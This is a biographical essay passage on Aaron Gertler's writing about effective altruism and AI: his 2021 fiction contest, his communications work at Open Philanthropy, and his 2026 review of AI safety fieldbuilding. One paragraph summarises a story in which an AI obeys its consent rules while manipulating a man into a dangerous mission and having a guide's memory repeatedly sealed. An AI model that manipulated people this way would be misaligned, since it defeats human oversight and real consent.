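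He mentioned in 2021 that one of the first essays in the *Handbook* was "500 Million, But Not A Single One More", about the eradication of smallpox. A newcomer who started at the beginning would therefore read about a global health success early on. That partly answers the complaint, since first impressions matter in an introduction, but it leaves open how much space AI risk took up later and how the *Handbook* explained it.

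### The Creative Writing Contest

The smallpox essay was also one of Gertler's models for his last large project at CEA. In September 2021 he announced a competition for stories and creative nonfiction that could interest a stranger in effective altruism in a single sitting. Gertler argued in *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest* (2021) that fiction had already brought people in. He credited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction, with introducing many readers to AI risk, but most such stories took dozens of chapters to reveal their ideas. He also thought contests might be a better use of money than the Forum Prize, because they could get people to write things they would not have written otherwise.

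CEA put up $10,000, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a donor, added $12,000. People could enter their own work, old or new, or nominate somebody else's for a small referral bonus. Entries did not have to deal with a popular cause, but Gertler included AI among his suggestions. He asked for fiction about the danger from AI that was "catchy enough to finally knock out paperclips" as the standard example, adding "(Please?)". This is one of the few places in these years where he said what he thought AI safety's supporters were doing badly. He had recently reposted a list in which an imagined sceptic made fun of the paperclip example.

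Professional writers soon found a problem with the rules. Gertler had asked for entries to be posted on the Forum, but most magazines treat a story that has appeared online as already published, and either pay much less for it or refuse it. One writer told him that the profit motive might therefore work against the contest. Gertler first suggested that losing authors could turn their posts back into drafts. When he learned that this would not help, he opened a private submission form, which the eventual winner used.

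*Creative Writing Contest* (2021) reported that the contest had 44 entries by mid-October, including nominations, with two weeks left. The final panel consisted of Gertler, the journalist Kelsey Piper, and three fiction writers: Alexander Wales, Alicorn and DaystarEld. He planned for the judges to divide up the entries, recommend their favourites to one another and choose the winners by discussion, without considering karma. Gertler was still offering feedback on drafts, and promised to pass any entry he had already seen to another judge.

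The results came out on 26 December, after Gertler had left CEA, and he apologised for having been the slowest judge. The $10,000 first prize went to "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", by a user called atb, about a witch who tries to trap Death in a spell. It was also popular with readers, with 378 karma on the EA Forum's *Creative Writing Contest* page, more than twice the score of the contest's announcement. Two stories tied for second place, but Gertler had promised that nonfiction would receive at least one of the top prizes, so the judges gave three second prizes of $3,000 instead of two. Gertler's *Creative Writing Contest* (2021) also lists three third prizes of $1,000 and eight honorable mentions of $250. The prizes totalled $24,000, slightly more than CEA had advertised.

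Among the 15 winners, the story most clearly about AI was Jamie Wahls's *Utopia, LOL* (2017), which received an honorable mention. A user had nominated it after it appeared in the magazine *Strange Horizons*. A man named Charlie wakes from cryonic storage into a far future where an AI called Allocator looks after trillions of people living in simulated worlds. Allocator's programmers feared that it might wipe out humanity, so they forbade it to create minds or extend its influence beyond the solar system, and required it to get a clear "yes" before doing anything to a person.

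Allocator keeps to these rules and gets what it wants anyway. It needs a human pilot to look for new material among the stars, on a trip with a one in five chance of no return. It gives Charlie a cheerful guide, Kit, and lets him spend ten years in an elvish paradise, knowing that he will become bored and long to be useful. When Kit works this out and warns him, Allocator admits it, and Charlie consents. Kit then realises that she has done this many times before, agreeing each time to have her memory sealed, and she agrees again.

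Wahls's story about AI risk is cleverer than the paperclip scenario, because nothing goes wrong under the programmers' rules. A safeguard that depends on consent offers little protection against a system that can predict what will make a person consent. But Gertler needed a story that could be retold in one sentence, and this one is much harder to retell that way. Wahls also leaves the reader unsure whether anyone has been harmed, since Charlie does seem happier.

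*The Dark Green Bottle* did not win a prize, but it came closer to the brief. A king hears that two bottles in the desert hold spirits that grant wishes. One adviser urges him to hurry before someone worse gets there, and another warns that if everyone reasons that way, they will all rush and wish badly. In the cave they find that one bottle is clear and the other is too dark to see into. When the king touches the dark one, he has a vision of a spirit that grants a wish for happy subjects by fixing their faces into smiles with hooks. He decides to wait before making a wish. An author's note explains the four dangers in the parable: racing, misuse, badly designed systems and badly chosen goals. The note makes the lesson clear to beginners, but it also suggests that the author did not trust the story to convey it alone.

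Some readers wanted the winning stories as audio, and one recorded the first-prize story for a podcast. Another thought it would also be valuable to record some conversations that the AI safety group MIRI had recently published. Commenters liked the idea, and one promised up to $1,500 of his own money for good recordings of the stories or the conversations.

DaystarEld later ran a contest entirely about AI, with a first prize of $1,500. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports between 33 and 40 entries in about two months. Richard Ngo won with "The King and the Golem", a story about trust. A commenter on *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest* worried that the stories would circulate only among people already in the movement. One of the top winners from 2021 shared the concern and thought this would probably happen unless somebody worked to prevent it.

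## Writing for Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, 2022–2026

Gertler announced on 25 November 2021 that he was leaving CEA. In January 2022 he became communications officer at Open Philanthropy, where he expected to help the organisation's researchers "publish more of their work". He told Forum users that his comments would be less frequent "but probably spicier". One reader was sorry to see him go but thought the loss would be well worth it if more of Open Philanthropy's material became public.

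### Four years in communications

Only part of that job is public. In June 2022 Gertler announced Open Philanthropy's new website on the Forum. In February 2024 he posted a list of social science research that the organisation wanted to see on global health and wellbeing. That December he posted a technical report on the dangers of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that an Open Philanthropy grantee had worked with the scientists behind the report.

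FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and some of Gertler's work after that was probably damage control. In a later Forum comment, he wrote that the collapse "made my job much harder for the next year". He added that the movement's reputation now seemed to depend more on AI safety, and on its older ideas about charity, than on FTX. He made this remark about AI under his own name, but it concerns publicity, not the size of the risk.

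On the Forum, Gertler did more to publicise Open Philanthropy's AI work before he worked there than after. In 2020 he reposted its account of its AI governance grants and two of its reports on related subjects. None of his post titles from 2022 to 2025 mentions AI.

Gertler may have done a good deal of uncredited work. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a reading guide to its staff's writing on AI, signed only "Open Philanthropy Staff". The guide summarised work by Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and others, and warned that the organisation had no "institutional view" on AI because its staff often disagreed. The byline does not show how much of the guide Gertler wrote, if any.

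The organisation later advertised a separate communications job for AI, with a deadline in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Comms Officer (AI)* lists duties that include helping AI staff draft and refine blog posts, preparing them for interviews and advising them on sensitive decisions. The advert is not evidence that Gertler had been doing this work, but readers could not have known if he had, because editors seldom get a byline for it.

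### The new name and the AI strategy

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Naina Bajekal, who had joined in 2024 as its first director of communications, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that one of her priorities on arrival was to re-examine how the organisation presented itself. Publicly, Gertler's role was to announce the change on the Forum and answer questions there.

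In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Gertler (2025) wrote that people had confused the old name with others, including some journalists who had arrived at meetings thinking that Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI. His only other point about AI was that the organisation had divided its programme for building capacity against global catastrophes between a fund for AI and a fund for catastrophic risks in general, though the team and its work stayed the same.

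The chief executive, Alexander Berger, went further in the essay that Gertler linked to, claiming that the organisation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). He also argued that philanthropists should pay for safety because competition leads companies to spend too little on it. A company that advances AI collects the rewards quickly, he reasoned, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people.

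Berger and the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, had set out the funding strategy in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* shortly before the change of name. They named three dangers: people using AI for extreme harm, such as designing bioweapons; humanity losing control of advanced AI agents; and changes too fast for institutions to handle, which might set off a war by accident. They divided the grants into "visibility" (work to find out what new systems can do), "safeguards" (technical and political protections) and "capacity" (the people and organisations needed for both).

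Berger and Oehlsen were typically sceptical of AI regulations that would do little about the worst risks. To explain why the early grants had gone mostly to research and training, they quoted Muehlhauser's doubts about regulation from the account that Gertler had reposted. There is no sign that Gertler helped them write the strategy, but it was the source of his next piece of writing on AI. Under "capacity", Berger and Oehlsen described a severe shortage of talent and infrastructure, which Gertler wrote about after he changed jobs.

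### The fieldbuilding review

Gertler now writes web content for 80,000 Hours. He joined after the organisation decided in 2025 to focus on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its staff thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030.

Gertler's fullest signed writing on AI is *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review that 80,000 Hours published on 13 April 2026. He wrote it as "we", so it gives his employer's view as well as his own. Fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting the people who work on a problem. His examples include courses, fellowships, student groups, conferences, grantmaking, shared offices and podcasts. By that definition, he had been a fieldbuilder for most of his career.

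Gertler begins by noting that the number of people working full time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, an increase he puts at 3,000%. That is roughly 50% a year. He accepts that public excitement about language models caused some of this growth, but does not think the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting.

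His main evidence is a survey of people in the field by Coefficient Giving, in which over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important influences on their path. Asya Bergal, who makes fieldbuilding grants there, gave the details in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). In 2023 her team asked 329 people to list the four things that had most influenced their careers, without giving them options to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Only 11 people, or 3%, named the EA Forum.

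Bergal was more careful with these figures than Gertler, who gives none of her warnings. She noted that her team had gathered respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do fieldbuilding themselves. Her team also funded many of the projects, which may have brought those projects to respondents' minds, and the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. A further limitation is that the survey covered people who were already in the field or likely to enter it. It can't show how many others took the same courses and did something else, or how many respondents would have entered the field anyway.

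Individual stories show more clearly how this influence works, although Bergal admitted to choosing hers selectively. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told her that he discovered effective altruism through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan fiction that Gertler had praised when he announced his writing contest. Nanda expected to go into finance. On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he didn't need to be certain about AI safety before trying it, and put him in touch with people working on it. He later nearly accepted a trading firm's offer, but chose a year of internships instead. The call plausibly influenced his career, though it's hard to say how much.

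Gertler's other main claim is that too few people do this work. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows of all other kinds. IAPS, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship. According to Gertler, leaders across the field broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should be building the field instead.

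The IAPS case is the most persuasive of these because it compares demand for two jobs at one organisation. The ratio of nearly seven to one is harder to interpret, because it shows the present split but not what the right one would be, and the 300 include future policy staff and journalists as well as fieldbuilders. If fieldbuilders have trained many researchers and hardly anyone to run things, more fieldbuilding of the same kind would also make the imbalance worse. Gertler proposes opening new routes, and points to the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains AI journalists and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms.

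In a note, he agreed with Bergal that many of the people safety organisations are now hiring could found or help start fieldbuilding organisations, and would do more good that way. When she put this to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he said he did not know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

Bergal also commented on a draft of Gertler's review. Her team funds both 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, his main example, and Gertler had until recently worked for her employer. Most of the evidence in the review comes from people who do fieldbuilding or fund it, though none of this makes its argument wrong.

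### Working through the BlueDot example

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs. Gertler reports that it has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. He supposes that the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field. BlueDot would then be responsible for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven staff.

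"10% more likely" can mean two things, which lead to similar estimates here. If one in ten of the 1,000 would otherwise have done something else, the courses added 100 people. If the courses multiplied everyone's chance of joining by 1.1, about 909 would have joined anyway and the courses added 91, or 13 for each member of staff.

The size of the effect matters much more. Gertler did not measure it, but offers 10% as a cautious guess. The results below use other guesses and assume 1,000 alumni in the field.

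| Assumed effect of the courses | Extra careers | Extra careers per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | about 14 |
| 5% | 50 | about 7 |
| 2% | 20 | about 3 |
| 0.7% | 7 | 1 |

Even if the effect is only 2%, each member of staff has added about three careers and given up one. BlueDot would have added fewer people than it employs only if the effect were below 0.7%. The argument's best feature is that a sceptic can cut Gertler's guess by four-fifths and still find that BlueDot has added more than one career per employee.

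But the calculation treats every career as equal, whereas Gertler writes elsewhere in the review that the best people in a field are considerably more productive than their peers. Suppose that a BlueDot employee would have been worth three typical alumni as a researcher. At 10% the employee still contributes far more by teaching, but at 2% the advantage disappears. The people most able to build a successful organisation may well have been unusually good at other work too.

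In a note, 80,000 Hours lists other omissions: some students will take jobs later, some alumni will leave the field, and course facilitators who are not on staff deserve part of the credit. Gertler still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. Two further omissions seem to me more important for someone choosing a career.

The figure of 14 is an average that divides everything BlueDot has achieved since 2021 among its seven current staff, but a reader deciding whether to apply needs to know what an eighth employee would add. That could be much less than 14, because the courses are already written and BlueDot's reputation is already established. Shared credit is another problem. A single researcher might have been helped by a student group, a BlueDot course, a call with 80,000 Hours and a fellowship. Each organisation could truthfully report that the person would not have joined without it,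 but adding up their totals would count the same career four times.

### Harms and objections

Gertler acknowledges that fieldbuilding has personal drawbacks. It impresses outsiders less than research or a job in a senator's office, offers less training from experienced colleagues, and has no standard way in. The median technical job also pays more. He thinks people exaggerate these drawbacks, because successful projects grow fast and their founders get to know everyone. He also grants that direct work can build the field. An academic can train dozens of students while doing research, and California's AI bill SB 1047 probably introduced many policymakers to the subject.

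He then describes how fieldbuilding can do harm. A fieldbuilder might steer people away from something more useful, or into work that makes matters worse. New recruits might do promising work badly and alienate allies. Bad advice or a poor first impression might also put people off, and the most capable people may be the easiest to lose because they have high standards and good alternatives.

Gertler has seen such cases but believes they are much rarer than the successes. He argues that most fieldbuilding only prompts people to think harder about their careers, and that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. This fits rather badly with the rest of his case, because if a course or a call can redirect a whole career, it can presumably redirect one wrongly, and a student new to the subject is poorly placed to tell. He also thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad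 impression, but he is relying on the experience of those who stayed, and he acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

Some critics think the whole field has done more harm than good, for instance by drawing attention to how profitable AI could be. Gertler calls this "a valid reason to avoid fieldbuilding" and doesn't try to refute it. He suggests that these critics could instead build up the kinds of work they approve of.

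Readers on LessWrong argued the point at greater length under Bergal's post. One commenter wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to get people thinking about existential risk. The commenter added that anyone who counts those companies among the results of fieldbuilding should probably conclude that it has been "strongly net negative to date".

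One commenter replied that a critic who blames fieldbuilding for the companies must also credit it with the movement that worries about them. Without either, the world might have reached advanced AI a little later but less prepared. Another commenter agreed that the benefits had to count too, but still found a net harm "pretty plausible". Nobody can test what would have happened without fieldbuilding. The defenders have a stronger case about the future, since so much money now goes into AI for other reasons that a few more recruits are unlikely to speed it up much.

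A related worry is that people who train in AI safety go on to make AI more capable. One commenter answered with a hypothetical example. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme sends 500 people to each, the ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This is progress if the ratio is what matters. But the programme has also enlarged the capabilities workforce by 5%, which someone who thinks safety researchers mainly need more time would count as a loss.

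Real programmes seem to do much better than half. A commenter who called the alumni of MATS, a leading research fellowship, "our alumni" said that eight of them worked in safety for every one in capabilities. If the same ratio held for BlueDot, its 100 extra safety careers would come with about 12 capabilities jobs. Those jobs would cancel the benefit only if each capabilities worker did as much harm as eight safety workers did good. Another commenter objected that the labels "safety" and "capabilities" are misleading, because research that makes today's systems more reliable can also help companies build stronger ones.

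The labels obscure another loss, which a reader raised in the comments on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, about the organisation's video channel. This reader argued that 80,000 Hours had encouraged ethically motivated people to join AI companies and so drawn them away from academic work on safety and governance, where they could have criticised the companies and advised governments independently. Gertler's sum would not reflect this loss, since someone who moves from a university to a company still has a safety job.

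Other LessWrong readers doubted that newcomers would have time to become useful. One expected that perhaps half of the people starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and favored already putting less effort into beginners. Others answered that most of the field's value lies outside research, or that many recruits do useful work within a year. Gertler argues that AI progress will probably make a fieldbuilder's social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable. He may be right, but this is more reassuring for people who run fellowships than for the 2,000 research fellows.

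Gertler's case would be stronger if AI safety had more money to spend. In another note, 80,000 Hours suggested that donations to AI safety might surge if Anthropic went public, and that organisations would then need more people to hire. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith interviewed Berger about a large rise in giving. Such a rise would make skilled people scarcer relative to funds only if much of the money reached AI safety.

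Gertler had invited Forum users to suggest improvements to the review. But by mid-October 2026, 80,000 Hours had evidently not revised it. The figures were the same, and the review still recommended applying for a residency by 27 April.
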